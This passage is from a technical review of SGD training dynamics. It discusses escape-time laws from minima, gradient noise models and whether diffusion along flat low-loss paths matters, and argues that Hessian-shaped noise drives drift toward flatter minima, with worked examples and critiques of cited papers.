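*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) applies a similar escape law to distinguishable states. In one experiment, a network stayed in a simpler "rank-1" state for about 5,500 epochs, then abruptly jumped to "rank-2". In another, the jump came after about 1,500 epochs and the error on new data fell sharply. These jumps look much more like crossing a barrier than leaving a box does. But all three of the paper's experiments used a learning rate of 0.08 and a batch size of 64, so they don't test how the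 escape time depends on η/B.

Researchers still use the theory to compare training methods. For example, *Combining Adam and its Inverse Counterpart to Enhance Generalization of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2026) uses a mean escape time of this kind to compare a new optimiser, InvAdam, with Adam.

### When the noise grows with the loss

The formula of Xie and colleagues wrongly predicts a finite escape time for SGD even from a minimum where the loss is exactly zero. At such a minimum, every example has zero error and therefore zero gradient, so there is no noise and SGD does not move.

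Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2022), in *Power-Law Escape Rate of SGD*, build this into the theory. For squared error, an example's gradient is its prediction error times the gradient of the network's output. Squaring it gives twice the example's loss times a term that depends only on how the output responds to the weights. If these two factors are uncorrelated across examples, the average separates into a product, and near a minimum θ* the noise covariance is:

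C(θ) ≈ (2L(θ)/B) · H(θ*)

The noise now gets stronger as the weights climb out of the valley. Mori and colleagues simplify the problem by measuring time with a clock that runs faster where the loss is higher. On this clock, SGD behaves like a particle with constant noise on a different landscape, whose height is the logarithm of the loss. The barrier is then log L(saddle) − log L(minimum), which depends on the ratio of the two losses. Apart from a factor that depends on the curvatures, the escape time is:

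τ ∝ [L(saddle)/L(minimum)]^(B/(ηh) + 1 − n/2)

Here h is the curvature at the minimum along the way out, and n is the number of large Hessian eigenvalues at the minimum.

Suppose B/(ηh) is 10 and n is 10, so the power is 6. If the loss rises from 0.1 at the minimum to 0.2 at the top of the barrier, it doubles, which contributes a factor of 2⁶ = 64 to the escape time. If it rises from 0.001 to 0.101, the barrier is still 0.1 high, but the loss grows 101-fold and the factor is about a trillion. The formula of Xie and colleagues gives both minima the same escape time if their curvatures match.

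Both theories predict that sharper minima are easier to leave, and that a lower learning rate η or a larger batch size B makes escape slower. Mori and colleagues also predict that SGD avoids minima with many steep directions. In their theory, a minimum becomes unstable once the number of steep directions, n, exceeds 2(B/(ηh) + 1), where h is now the largest Hessian eigenvalue.

For networks that fit their training data closely, it is better to assume that the noise scales with the loss. Zhang and colleagues point out that multiplying the loss by 10 multiplies the Hessian by 10 but the noise covariance by 100, so a general law relating the two needs an extra factor that grows with the loss. Mori and colleagues derive their formula for squared error but report that the noise seems to scale with the loss for cross-entropy too. In the coin model, when every toss is heads and p = 0.98, the squared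 gradient divided by the curvature is 0.0204, almost the same as the loss of 0.0202.

Mori and colleagues' test of the escape law has a weakness similar to the one in the earlier experiments. It is hard to tell when a network crosses a barrier, so they recorded when the loss first exceeded a threshold. They also assume that the steep directions stay fixed throughout the valley and that SGD does not move along any other direction.

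Researchers still use several noise models. *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect* (2026) lists noise that is equal in all directions, noise proportional to the Hessian, and noise proportional to both the loss and the Hessian. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) contrasts the exponential and power laws with escape under heavy-tailed noise, where a single large jump can carry the weights out of a minimum. The height of the barrier would matter much less under such noise than under either law.

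### Measuring sharpness with the Fisher matrix

All these escape times depend on the scale of the weights, since rescaling a network's layers changes its curvatures without changing its outputs. Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026), in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, try to remove this dependence by measuring curvature relative to the Fisher matrix G. Their sharpness is the sum of the eigenvalues of G⁻¹H, which rescaling leaves unchanged. They argue that SGD favours minima where it is small, and assume that:

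- the Fisher matrix is positive definite, so the network's predictions respond to a change of weights in any direction;
- the training loss is zero at every minimum;
- the gradient noise is proportional to the Fisher matrix, with strength η/B;
- loss barriers separate the minima.

The first two assumptions conflict. A classifier with zero cross-entropy gives every correct label a probability of 1, so its Fisher matrix is zero.

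The derivation also has a gap. Ahmed and colleagues propose that the long-run density of the weights is proportional to exp(−BL/η), but this satisfies their own balance condition in general only if G is twice the identity matrix, which means equal noise in all directions. They acknowledge that the probability they calculate for a valley depends only on the Hessian, and that they introduce the Fisher matrix by rewriting the expression algebraically. The new sharpness is also in tension with Xie and colleagues' starting point, because if the Fisher matrix equals the Hessian, G⁻¹H is the identity at every minimum and the sharpness is just the number of weights.

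The experiments give some support to the assumption about noise. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the variances of the gradient noise had a cosine similarity of at least 0.98 with the diagonal of the Fisher matrix. Training with larger batches also ended at sharper points. On MNIST, the Fisher-based sharpness rose from 388 at batch size 32 to 71,656 at batch size 512, while test accuracy fell from 98.5% to 97.7%. But all the MNIST networks trained for 20 epochs, so those with batch size 512 took a sixteenth as many steps as those with batch size 32. The ordinary sum of Hessian eigenvalues rose almost exactly in proportion to the Fisher-based sharpness, so these runs don't show any advantage of the new measure.

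Requiring G to be positive definite also rules out any direction in which the weights can move without changing the network's predictions. Rescaling the layers of a ReLU network moves the weights in such a direction, so the assumption excludes the symmetry that motivated the new measure.

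## The argument that diffusion along flat paths can be ignored

If escapes become exponentially rarer as the barrier gets higher, almost all escapes from a valley should follow the lowest route. The nearly flat paths that Draxler and colleagues found would then matter far more than any route over a saddle, so Xie and colleagues need a reason to ignore them.

### How the flat paths drop out

Xie and colleagues first make this claim under the heading "Escape paths", where they set up their theory. They define a critical path as one on which the slope perpendicular to the path is zero and the curvature perpendicular to it is never negative. When noise is weak, nearly all runs stay close to such paths, so the most likely escape routes must be among them. Flat low-loss paths and paths over high saddles both fit this definition. But Xie and colleagues take the escape routes to be local MEPs, which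 have high saddles, and dismiss the flat paths in one sentence: "The density diffusion along MEPs, which are strictly flat, is ignorable".

They give the reason in their discussion, under "Low dimensional diffusion". Most Hessian eigenvalues of a large network are close to zero, and "zero eigenvalues indicate zero diffusion along the corresponding directions". They infer that diffusion can also be ignored along the "essentially flat" paths of Draxler and colleagues, and that training selects a minimum mainly in the few directions with large eigenvalues.

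Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Near a minimum, gradient noise is proportional to the Hessian.
2. The curvature in the direction of a strictly flat path is zero.
3. SGD therefore has no noise along such a path.
4. The low-loss paths between real networks are flat enough for this to hold in practice.
5. Nothing else moves probability along these paths.

If all five premises are true, a run can change valleys only by crossing a saddle, and escape times determine which minimum training selects. Xie and colleagues never state premise 5, but their conclusion depends on it.

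Fjellström and Nyström (2022) repeat the sentence about zero eigenvalues in the abstract of *Deep Learning, Stochastic Gradient Descent and Diffusion Maps*. In the body of the paper, they write more cautiously that "one may be inclined to ignore" these directions and that a quantitative theory is still lacking.

They also looked for the low-dimensional motion that the argument predicts. They trained two networks with 515 weights each, one to classify iris flowers and one to predict the fuel consumption of cars, and recorded the weights at each of 2,400 steps. Then they applied diffusion maps, a method that finds simple structure in a set of points by simulating random walks between neighbouring points. The method found 17 significant dimensions for the iris network and 18 for the car network.

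This only weakly supports the claim about noise. Training on the full set of flowers at every step, which has no gradient noise, also gave 17 dimensions, so the low number can't be due to noise avoiding the flat directions. The count also depends on a scale the researchers have to choose. At the scale given by one published rule, the count was 868, more than the number of weights, and they settled on a larger scale after comparing the results.

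### Noise where the curvature is close to zero

Noise is only approximately proportional to curvature, but this argument relies on the proportionality only where the curvature is very low. There, the main correction is the power law that Zhang and colleagues fitted between noise and curvature, and it strengthens the argument. Their theory puts the power between 1 and 2. If one direction has a ten-thousandth of the curvature of another, it has a ten-thousandth of the noise when the power is 1, and about a 400,000th when the power is 1.4. Their fits apply within single fully connected layers, so they may not carry over to a path that changes every layer at once.

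Measurements of how far the weights fluctuate also support this argument. *Stochastic Gradient Descent and Anomaly of Variance-flatness Relation in Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) summarises a result by Feng and colleagues, who tracked the weights during training and split their motion into perpendicular directions. The weights varied less in flatter directions, whereas a particle in a physical system at a fixed temperature varies more in them.

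The checks by Xie and colleagues are less informative about very flat directions than their high correlations suggest. They report that noise and curvature agree especially well in flat directions, but their main MNIST plot, drawn along the Hessian's eigenvectors, includes only entries between 0.0001 and 0.5, so it omits those closest to zero.

Gradient noise can also persist along a flat path. Suppose the loss on one training example rises steadily from 0.1 to 0.2 along the path while the loss on another falls steadily from 0.2 to 0.1. The average stays at 0.15, so the path is level and has no curvature. But with a batch size of one, SGD follows the gradient of a single example's loss, so each step moves it one way or the other along the path.

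A defender of the argument can reply that well-trained networks leave little room for such trade-offs. Gradient noise vanishes where every example's loss is zero, and the best DenseNet path on CIFAR-10 comes close, with a training loss that peaks at 0.0026. The ResNet-56 path on CIFAR-100 peaks near 0.3, which leaves much more room for some examples' losses to rise while others fall. Neither Draxler and colleagues nor Xie and colleagues measured the gradient noise along a low-loss path, which would test this reply directly.

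Premise 2 is safer because it holds on any curve of exact minima, and premise 3 then follows if the noise is proportional to the Hessian. But the low-loss paths between real classifiers are not curves of exact minima, so premises 2 and 3 can hold only approximately on them. The argument depends on whether the approximation is good enough.

### Injected noise and the escape formula

The argument doesn't apply to random noise that has the same strength D in every direction, as in the white-noise version of gradient descent. Curvature doesn't affect this noise, so runs spread along a flat path as √(2Dt). Xie and colleagues used D = 0.0002 in some of their tests of this method. At a learning rate of 0.1, 100,000 steps correspond to t = 10,000, so this noise would spread the runs by about 2 along the path. They also warn that if the added noise is too strong, the weights wander at random, whatever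 the loss.

Ordinary training doesn't add noise of this kind. Many people use dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, but its noise also seems to depend on how sharp the landscape is. In the experiments in *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Dropout Algorithm* (2023), its variance was large in sharp directions and small in flat ones.

The escape formula cannot settle the question, because it assumes a barrier several times larger than the noise strength D. On a path with no barrier and no curvature, its exponent contains zero divided by zero.

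For a path with a slight rise, the formula does give an answer. Its exponent depends on the barrier's height divided by the curvature. Halving the loss everywhere along a path halves both, so lowering the barrier this way never changes the exponent. The ResNet-20 path has a rise of 0.0162. If we use the illustrative curvature of 0.00005 from earlier and assume that the peak is as curved as the minimum, then with a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch size of 128 the exponent is about 800,000, and by this formula no run would ever cross.

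That number depends on the noise shrinking along with the curvature, but the conclusion holds even if it doesn't. If the noise along the path were as strong as in a direction with curvature 1, which is 20,000 times stronger than premise 1 allows, the barrier would still be about 41 times D and crossings would be extremely rare. The ratio falls to about 4, where the formula stops being reliable, only if the noise is as strong as in a direction with curvature 10. A rise that is negligible for the network's accuracy can therefore seriously hinder diffusion. However, the true minimum energy path may be lower than the one AutoNEB found, so the argument should also work for a path with no rise.

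### How far weak noise can carry the weights

The obvious objection to premise 4 is that small is not zero, so the size of the effect matters.

Suppose a path is exactly level but some noise remains along it, as much as premise 1 assigns to a direction with curvature 0.001. With a learning rate η of 0.1 and a batch size B of 128, each step adds a variance of

η² × 0.001 / B = 0.01 × 0.001 / 128 ≈ 0.000000078

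After 100,000 steps, or about 256 epochs of CIFAR-10, the variance is 0.0078, so the typical distance travelled is its square root, about 0.09. For comparison, the two VGG-16 networks that Garipov and colleagues joined by two different bends were 50 apart.

| Noise along the path matches a curvature of | Spread after 100,000 steps | Steps needed to spread by 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.09 | 32 billion |
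| 0.1 | 0.9 | 320 million |
| 10 | 9 | 3.2 million |

Even with the noise of a steep direction, diffusion would cover less than a fifth of the distance in 100,000 steps. Momentum, which makes each step continue part of the previous one, widens the spread tenfold at the common setting of 0.9, but that only raises the first figure from 0.09 to 0.9. If the path has a curvature of 0.001, the slope pulls the runs back, and without momentum the spread levels off at about 0.02.

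The real spread is probably smaller still, because the estimate treats the noise at each step as independent of the noise before it. Kühn and Rosenow (2023), in *Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent*, point out that this is wrong for the usual way of training networks, which goes through every example exactly once per epoch. If the weights hardly move during an epoch, the minibatch gradients average to the full gradient, so the noise adds up to zero over the epoch, and later noise cancels any push from earlier noise.

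This cancellation makes little difference in a steep direction, because the slope pulls the weights back before the opposite pushes arrive. In a flat direction nothing pulls them back, so the pushes cancel. In the example above, the spread would reach only about 0.003 midway through an epoch and return to zero at the end, instead of growing to 0.09.

The exact cancellation requires each example's gradient to stay the same for a whole epoch, which is only roughly true late in training. Kühn and Rosenow tested their theory on LeNet, a small image classifier, in the 5,000 directions with the largest Hessian eigenvalues. The noise over 20 epochs closely matched their prediction. Their theory also implied loss fluctuations 62% smaller than if the weights varied equally in every direction. They argue that Feng and colleagues' method of splitting up the motion introduced large errors, but they too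 found that the weights vary less in sufficiently flat directions.

A better objection is that a large network has very many nearly flat directions. If the runs spread by 0.09 in each of 10,000 of them, a typical run ends up about 9 away from where it started, since the total distance is the square root of the sum of the squares. The run still moves only 0.09 along any one path, so this doesn't help it reach a particular distant minimum, but it could end up at a different low-loss point with different behaviour on new data. Premise 4 is therefore well supported for travel along a given path, but less so as a claim that diffusion in flat directions doesn't affect where training ends. The cancellation within each epoch weakens this objection too, because it cuts the total distance from 9 to at most about 0.3.

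### Runs that get stuck on flat ground

*Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* tests the claim on landscapes with one or two weights. It calls a direction degenerate if the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue in that direction. The model multiplies each input by a polynomial in the weights. In such models, the noise covariance is proportional to the Hessian near a critical point, where the slope is zero.

With one weight, SGD readily escaped from a sharp minimum to a flat one when the learning rate was high enough, and the fraction of runs still in the sharp minimum fell exponentially. When both minima were degenerate, no run escaped during the simulation. This is what Xie and colleagues would predict. Moving the two minima further apart raised the barrier between them but also made the sharp minimum sharper. The runs escaped more easily, so sharpness affected escape more than barrier height did.

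The experiments with two weights are closer to the case of a low-loss path. In one landscape, a level line of minima leads to a point flatter than any other on the line. The loss rises so slowly on either side of the line that the curvature is zero across it as well as along it. Runs that approached the line got stuck on it at a constant distance from the flattest point, although no barrier stood in the way.

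In another landscape, the line is just as level, but the loss curves upwards on either side of it. The runs did not get stuck there, because minibatch noise knocked them off the line and the slope beside it pushed them along the line towards the flattest point. Noise along the line was zero in both cases, so this result supports premise 3 but counts against premise 5.

The model also makes premise 3 easy to satisfy. All its predictions depend on the weights through the same polynomial, so a path that keeps the polynomial constant keeps every prediction constant, and no example's loss can rise while another's falls. Such trade-offs are possible along the paths between real image classifiers, because the function changes along those paths.

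### Slow diffusion in degenerate regions

In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) give evidence from real networks. They compare late training to fluid seeping through porous rock, where narrow, winding passages slow the spread.

They describe a region of low loss with two numbers. The local learning coefficient λ measures how quickly the volume of good weights shrinks as one lowers the limit on the loss: the volume within a loss of ε of the minimum is proportional to ε^λ. A low λ means a large, very degenerate region. The spectral dimension dₛ measures how fast SGD spreads into the volume available. Together they give the distance R from the starting point after a time t:

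R ∝ t^(dₛ/2λ)

Hennick and De Baerdemacker prove that, with a small learning rate, dₛ is at most λ in the long run, so the weights spread no faster than in ordinary diffusion, which has an exponent of ½. This bound on dₛ is lower in more degenerate regions, and they use this to explain why large flat regions trap SGD.

Small language models that had finished training were trained further on the same data. The distance their weights moved grew as a power of the number of training steps. The exponent was 0.33 for a model with 1 million weights, 0.32 for one with 15 million and 0.49 for one with 33 million. For two ResNets, the exponent was 0.004, so ten times as many steps would increase the distance by about 1%.

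These numbers confirm that late movement is often slow, but they are weaker evidence that degeneracy is the cause. Hennick and De Baerdemacker calculate dₛ by fitting the formula to the measured distances, so a good fit shows that the distance follows a power law but doesn't test the explanation. The largest language model moved almost exactly as in ordinary diffusion. They trained the ResNets first with an adaptive optimiser and then with SGD at a low learning rate. Moving far in the first stage and then taking tiny steps in the second could produce a very small exponent on any landscape. Their best evidence is that, across many networks trained on MNIST, the average learning coefficient was strongly correlated with the total distance travelled.

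They also assume that the distribution of weights eventually settles down. They acknowledge that label noise could instead sustain a steady flow through weight space, but leave that possibility to future work.

### Trained networks keep moving

SGD keeps moving the weights of trained networks, which one might not expect if it stopped wherever the loss is flat. In *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021) took three VGG networks and two ResNets that had finished training on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and trained them for ten more epochs. The networks' performance had stopped improving, but their weights kept moving at a constant speed and getting farther from their starting point.

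The squared distance grew as a power of the number of steps, with an exponent that differed from 1, its value for ordinary diffusion. The researchers varied the learning rate, batch size and momentum for a ResNet-18 over two epochs, and each setting changed the exponent. A higher learning rate made it smaller, so larger steps led to slower growth. The fitted exponent also increased with the length of the run, so any single value is hard to interpret.

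Chen, Qu and Gong (2021), in *Anomalous diffusion dynamics of learning in deep neural networks*, trained a ResNet-14 on CIFAR-10 for 500 epochs, or 24,000 steps. They measured how the squared distance between the weights at two points in training grew as a power of the time between them. Early in training, the exponent was above 1 over longer intervals. After about 21,000 steps it settled at 0.78, so an interval ten times as long multiplies the squared distance by about 6, compared with 10 in ordinary diffusion. A second run of 5,000 epochs still showed this slower diffusion.

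Neither group established that the weights moved along flat directions. Chen and colleagues added up the movement of all the weights without separating it by direction. Late in the run, points further apart did not differ more in loss than points close together. This is consistent with movement through a region of nearly constant loss, but the weights may instead have been fluctuating around one minimum.

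Kunin and colleagues looked at only two individual directions, both among the thirty steepest for the ResNet-18. The curvature in one was about six times that in the other, yet the weights spread about equally far in both. This agrees with the theory of Xie and colleagues, which predicts the same spread in every direction, but results from two steep directions give no information about the millions of flatter ones.

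We can still make an informed guess about the ResNets. At their learning rate and momentum, the number of steps noise needs to reach its full spread in a given direction is roughly 1,000 divided by the curvature in that direction. Ten epochs are about 50,000 steps, which is long enough for directions with a curvature well above 0.02 but not for those below it. If the ResNets were jiggling around fixed minima, the growth late in the run must have come mostly from directions with low curvature. These directions are much flatter than the steepest ones, but they are not completely flat, and Kunin and colleagues think that their ResNet-18 stayed in the same valley throughout. The continued motion therefore contradicts the idea that SGD comes to rest, but it doesn't show that SGD diffuses from one minimum to another along a flat path.

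### The premise about everything else

Premises 1 to 4 are each approximate, but together they make a good case that random spreading alone won't carry SGD along a low-loss path to a distant minimum. Xie and colleagues go further, writing that SGD hardly depends on the directions with little curvature, which they call "meaningless". They cite *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018), which reports that the gradient soon lies mostly in the few Hessian directions with the most curvature, about as many as there are classes in the data.

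Later experiments suggest that large gradients in the steepest directions do little to improve the network. In *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025), the training loss stopped falling when SGD could move only in those directions. When SGD could move only in the others, the loss fell just as it does in normal training. In *BSFA* (2025), changing the step size in the steep directions mainly affected stability, while changing it in the flatter ones strongly affected training speed. A likely reason is that SGD keeps bouncing from one side of a steep valley to the other, while its smaller steps in flatter directions add up.

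These experiments show that weak noise in a direction doesn't imply little movement in it, though they concern training that is still going downhill, so they don't show that anything moves the weights along a level path. In the estimate above, a typical random step was about 0.00028 long, and 100,000 of them moved the weights only 0.09. If they had all pointed the same way, they would have moved the weights 28, more than half the distance between the two VGG-16 networks. Premise 5 is that there is no such steady push, and it is the only premise left to examine.

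## How noise across a flat path pushes training along it

Noise can move the weights along a flat path even if none of it acts in that direction, as long as it acts across the path and the curvature across the path varies from place to place. A little algebra shows this for the network with two weights, u and v. With noisy labels, this network satisfies premises 1 to 3 exactly, so it is a clean test of premise 5, that nothing else moves probability along the path.

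### Two weights and a noisy label

As before, the network should output 1 when the input is 1. This time, each training step adds a fresh random error ε to the label, with mean zero and variance σ². The loss at that step is:

½(uv − 1 − ε)²

Averaged over ε, this is the old loss ½(uv − 1)² plus a constant, so the minima still form the curve uv = 1.

Write r = uv − 1 − ε for the error at one step. The gradient is r times (v, u), so SGD makes these updates:

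new u = u − ηrv

new v = v − ηru

On the curve, r equals −ε, so the gradient is pure noise. Its covariance matrix is exactly σ² times the Hessian, so the noise acts only across the curve.

The difference u² − v² gives the position on the curve. It is 0 at (1, 1), where the curvature across the curve is lowest, and 3.75 at (2, 0.5). Squaring the two updates and subtracting makes the terms in ηr cancel:

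new (u² − v²) = (1 − η²r²)(u² − v²)

Since r is squared, its sign doesn't matter. Unless the steps are very large, any noise brings the two weights closer to balance.

For example, suppose SGD starts at (2, 0.5) with a learning rate of 0.1, and the first ε is 0.5. SGD steps to (2.025, 0.6), and the imbalance falls from 3.75 to 3.741. If the next ε is −0.5, SGD steps back across the curve to about (1.982, 0.455). The opposite noise has undone most of the sideways movement, but the imbalance has fallen again, to 3.722. The imbalance falls both times because the gradient points along a curve on which u² − v² is constant, while SGD takes a straight step. That curve bends away from the step, so the step ends slightly closer to balance.

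With σ = 0.5, the label noise alone shrinks the imbalance by 0.25% per step, which would halve it in 277 steps. The weights also jitter around the curve, which raises the average r² by up to 27%, so from this start the imbalance halves in closer to 230 steps. After 1,000 steps the imbalance is about 0.2, and the curvature across the curve has fallen from 4.25 to 2.01, close to its minimum of 2.

Different runs also stay close together. If ε follows a bell curve, then by the time a typical run has halved its imbalance, about two thirds of runs have between 47% and 53% of their initial imbalance left. Runs drift a long way along the curve with almost no diffusion, so the drift determines which minimum training selects.

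Weaker noise doesn't change the endpoint. With a tenth of the label noise, σ = 0.05, the drift is a hundred times slower, but it still leads to (1, 1). So even with weak noise, SGD may end up far from where noise-free training would, depending on how long training lasts.

### Rescaling in larger networks

The same thing happens in any network where doubling some weights and halving others leaves the loss on every example unchanged. Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2025), in *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, prove a "law of balance" for two such groups of weights, u and w:

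d/dt (‖u‖² − ‖w‖²) = −(η/B)(uᵀC₁u − wᵀC₂w)

Here ‖u‖² is the sum of the squared weights in u, and the matrices C₁ and C₂ measure how much the gradients vary between examples. The law describes the continuous version of SGD and has no random term, because the noise cancels in this difference. It doesn't require the noise to be proportional to the Hessian or the weights to be close to a minimum. With one weight in each group and a batch size of one, it gives the decay rate found above, η²σ² per step.

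Ziyin and colleagues compared three algorithms on almost the same problem as the two-weight example. The imbalance u² − w² stayed constant under gradient descent without noise and decayed to zero under SGD. When they added noise of equal strength in every direction to gradient descent, the imbalance grew without limit as the weights diffused along the curve. Such noise is therefore a poor model of SGD on this curve.

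In a ReLU network, the law applies to each hidden neuron separately, with its incoming weights as one group and its outgoing weights as the other. SGD settles where the total gradient noise is equal in the two groups, though their weights may differ in size. In a trained network with 200 hidden neurons, the two noise terms in the law balanced exactly, but the weights of the two layers were only roughly balanced in size.

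### Averaging over the sideways motion

The drift doesn't depend on the symmetry that makes the two-weight example easy to solve. We can see this by returning to the trough L(x, y) = ½g(y)x², which has a level floor at x = 0 and curvature g(y) across it.

1. The slope of the loss in the y direction is ½g′(y)x². On the floor it is zero. On either side of the floor, it points towards higher curvature, so gradient descent moves the weights towards lower curvature.
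2. Noise keeps knocking the weights off the floor. The movement in x is fast and the movement in y is slow, so we can replace x² by its average at the current y, written ⟨x²⟩.
3. The average push along the floor is then −½g′(y)⟨x²⟩.

The weights drift as if the floor sloped, although the loss on it is constant. The imaginary height that would produce this push is called an effective potential. Its shape depends on the noise, because the noise determines ⟨x²⟩:

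| Noise | Average of x² | Effective potential | Random spreading along the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal in all directions, with strength T | T/g | (T/2) ln g | Yes |
| Proportional to the Hessian, ηH/(2B) | η/(2B) | (η/4B) g | None |

Di Carlo and colleagues derive the potential for noise that is equal in all directions, but they print it as T ln g instead of ½T ln g because they drop the ½ when differentiating ½g(y)x². Their potential gives the right direction for the push but doubles its strength. With the correct potential, runs spend time at each point of the path in proportion to 1/√g, so a stretch with curvature 100 gets about a third as much time as an equally long stretch with curvature 10. With the printed potential, it would get a tenth as much.

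This potential also explains why injected noise failed to hold the weights near (1, 1) in the two-weight example. Far out on the curve, the curvature is about u², so the predicted density falls only as 1/u. The total probability is then infinite, so the runs never settle into a steady distribution.

With Hessian-shaped noise, by contrast, the average of x² is the same everywhere, so y changes on average by −(η²/4B)g′(y) at each step. Nothing spreads the runs out again, so they keep moving until they reach a minimum of g. In the two-weight example, σ² replaces 1/B, and the formula again gives a decay of η²σ² per step.

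If there are several steep directions, their contributions add. Hessian-shaped noise then lowers the sum of the curvatures, while noise of equal strength in all directions lowers the sum of their logarithms, and therefore their product. The two kinds of noise can favor different places on the path. For example, a place with curvatures 10 and 1 has a smaller product than one with curvatures 4 and 4 (10 versus 16), but a larger sum (11 versus 8).

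How far this drift could carry a real network depends on how quickly the total curvature changes along the path. If it changes by 10 per unit of distance (an illustrative figure), then with a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch size of 128, the drift moves the weights by about 0.0002 per step, or 20 in 100,000 steps. With the same settings, weak noise along the path spread the runs by only 0.09. The drift would be smaller than this spread only if the total curvature changed by less than 0.05 per unit of distance.

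Xie and colleagues start from an equation that contains this drift, but the drift disappears when they approximate the loss in each valley by a quadratic with a fixed Hessian. In a trough with a fixed Hessian, g is constant, so g′ is zero and nothing pushes the weights along the floor. Their statement about density diffusion still holds, but it doesn't imply their conclusion that flat paths play no part in selecting a minimum.

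Yang and colleagues use the same averaging in their two-valley model, where the loss also varies along the slow direction. Hessian-shaped noise lowers the effective loss near the flatter minimum and raises it near the sharper one. In the long run, SGD therefore always favors the flatter valley more strongly than it would under ordinary thermal noise.

### What the theorems assume

The averaging argument is informal, but several groups have proved versions of it. They mostly study label noise, where the noise covariance is exactly proportional to the Hessian.

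Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, consider any network trained with squared error and fresh, bounded label noise, provided the first three derivatives of its output are bounded. Among weights with zero training error, they ask which ones attract SGD. The answer is those that are a local minimum, within the zero-error set, of

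R(θ) = (‖∇h(x₁)‖² + … + ‖∇h(xₙ)‖²) / n

where h(xᵢ) is the network's output on example i and the gradient is with respect to the weights. At zero error, R is the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, up to a constant factor. In the two-weight network, it is u² + v².

Experiments by Blanc and colleagues show how much this selection can matter. In one, they tried to recover a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 measurements. Training error quickly fell to zero with or without label noise. The error on new measurements stayed high without label noise but fell to zero with it, though much later than the training error. In another experiment, they fitted small ReLU networks to 12 points on a graph. Plain SGD produced a different curve from each random start, whereas SGD with label noise settled on simple curves that joined the points.

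The theorem describes only the neighbourhood of a single point. In the stretch of training that its proof covers, the weights move a distance that shrinks to zero with the learning rate. Damian, Ma and Lee joined many such stretches together in 2021. They showed that SGD with label noise reaches a nearly stationary point of the loss plus a sharpness penalty, and they extended the analysis to logistic loss. *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* then derived the whole motion in the limit of a small learning rate. If time is measured in units of 1/η² steps and the noise covariance is c times the Hessian, the weights obey:

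dY/dt = −¼ ∇ₜ tr(cH)

Here tr(cH) is c times the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, and ∇ₜ is the part of the gradient along the surface of minima. As in the trough, the equation has no random term. This result proves that, for this kind of noise, diffusion along the minima can vanish while drift continues.

The same paper gives an equation for noise of any shape. In it, noise along the surface causes random spreading, and noise across the surface causes drift. Correlation between the two adds further drift. The equation also allows for the opposing result in *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion*, where runs keep spreading in nearly flat directions at a rate proportional to the learning rate. Real networks may both drift and spread, since the losses on some examples can rise along a path while the losses on others fall.

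The time scale of 1/η² steps is important for comparing drift with escape over barriers. Escapes are thought to need a number of steps that grows at least as fast as exp(1/η). Leaving out all constants, the two compare as follows:

| Learning rate | Drift, 1/η² steps | Escape, exp(1/η) steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 22,000 |
| 0.05 | 400 | 490 million |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 3 × 10⁴³ |

The individual numbers mean little because they depend heavily on the constants. But as the learning rate falls, escape slows far more than drift. When noise is weak and barriers are high, as the escape theory assumes, drift along the minima should be the faster way to reach a different minimum, if a path connects the two.

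Momentum also favours drift over diffusion. *Flatter, Faster* (Cowsik, Can and Glorioso, 2022) finds that the drift time is proportional to (1 − β)²/η², where β is the momentum. The common setting of 0.9 therefore speeds up drift about a hundredfold, while increasing how far diffusion spreads the runs only tenfold. The gain is limited because stronger momentum also makes the sideways motion settle more slowly. Cowsik and colleagues calculate that training is fastest when 1 − β is proportional to η^(2/3), and their tests on a ResNet-18 supported this rule.

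All these results assume that the minima form a smooth surface with the same number of steep directions at every point. Many networks violate this assumption somewhere. The loss x²y², for instance, has minima on both axes, and the curvature vanishes where the axes cross. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) allows such crossings, but only for noise of equal strength in all directions. For minibatch noise, the best evidence is the experiment described earlier. Runs slid along a level line if the loss curved upwards beside it, and got stuck if the curvature across the line was zero. The averaging argument predicts both results, because without curvature there is no Hessian-shaped noise to push the weights off the line.

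The drift might also stop at a point that is flatter than its neighbours but sharper than other minima elsewhere. Gatmiry, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization*, rule this out for one class of two-layer networks. They prove that SGD with label noise reaches the flattest zero-loss solution from any starting point, in a number of steps roughly proportional to 1/(η²σ²). At that solution, all the neurons respond identically to any given training example. The proof requires at least as many input dimensions as training examples, and an activation function such as x³ + x, so it doesn't cover ReLU networks. No comparable guarantee exists for the image classifiers whose minima people have joined by low-loss paths.

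### Drift with ordinary minibatches

Wei and Schwab (2019), in *How Noise Affects the Hessian Spectrum in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, do without added label noise. They assume a valley of connected minima, minibatch noise proportional to the Hessian, and sideways motion that has already settled into a steady state. The sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, S, then changes on average at each step by:

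−(η²/4B)(1 − B/n) ‖∇S‖²

where n is the number of training examples and ∇S is the gradient of S along the valley floor. The change is never positive, and it vanishes when the batch contains the whole training set.

They also looked for such a valley in real training runs, using a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs with label smoothing, which sets the target probability for the correct class a little below 1. From many points in each run, they continued without noise, using plain gradient descent, until the training loss was about 0.005 or less. This gave them a matching point on the valley floor for each starting point. They kept adding points until the loss also stayed low on the straight lines between neighbouring floor points, which took 2,700 points for the ResNet and 4,020 for the VGG.

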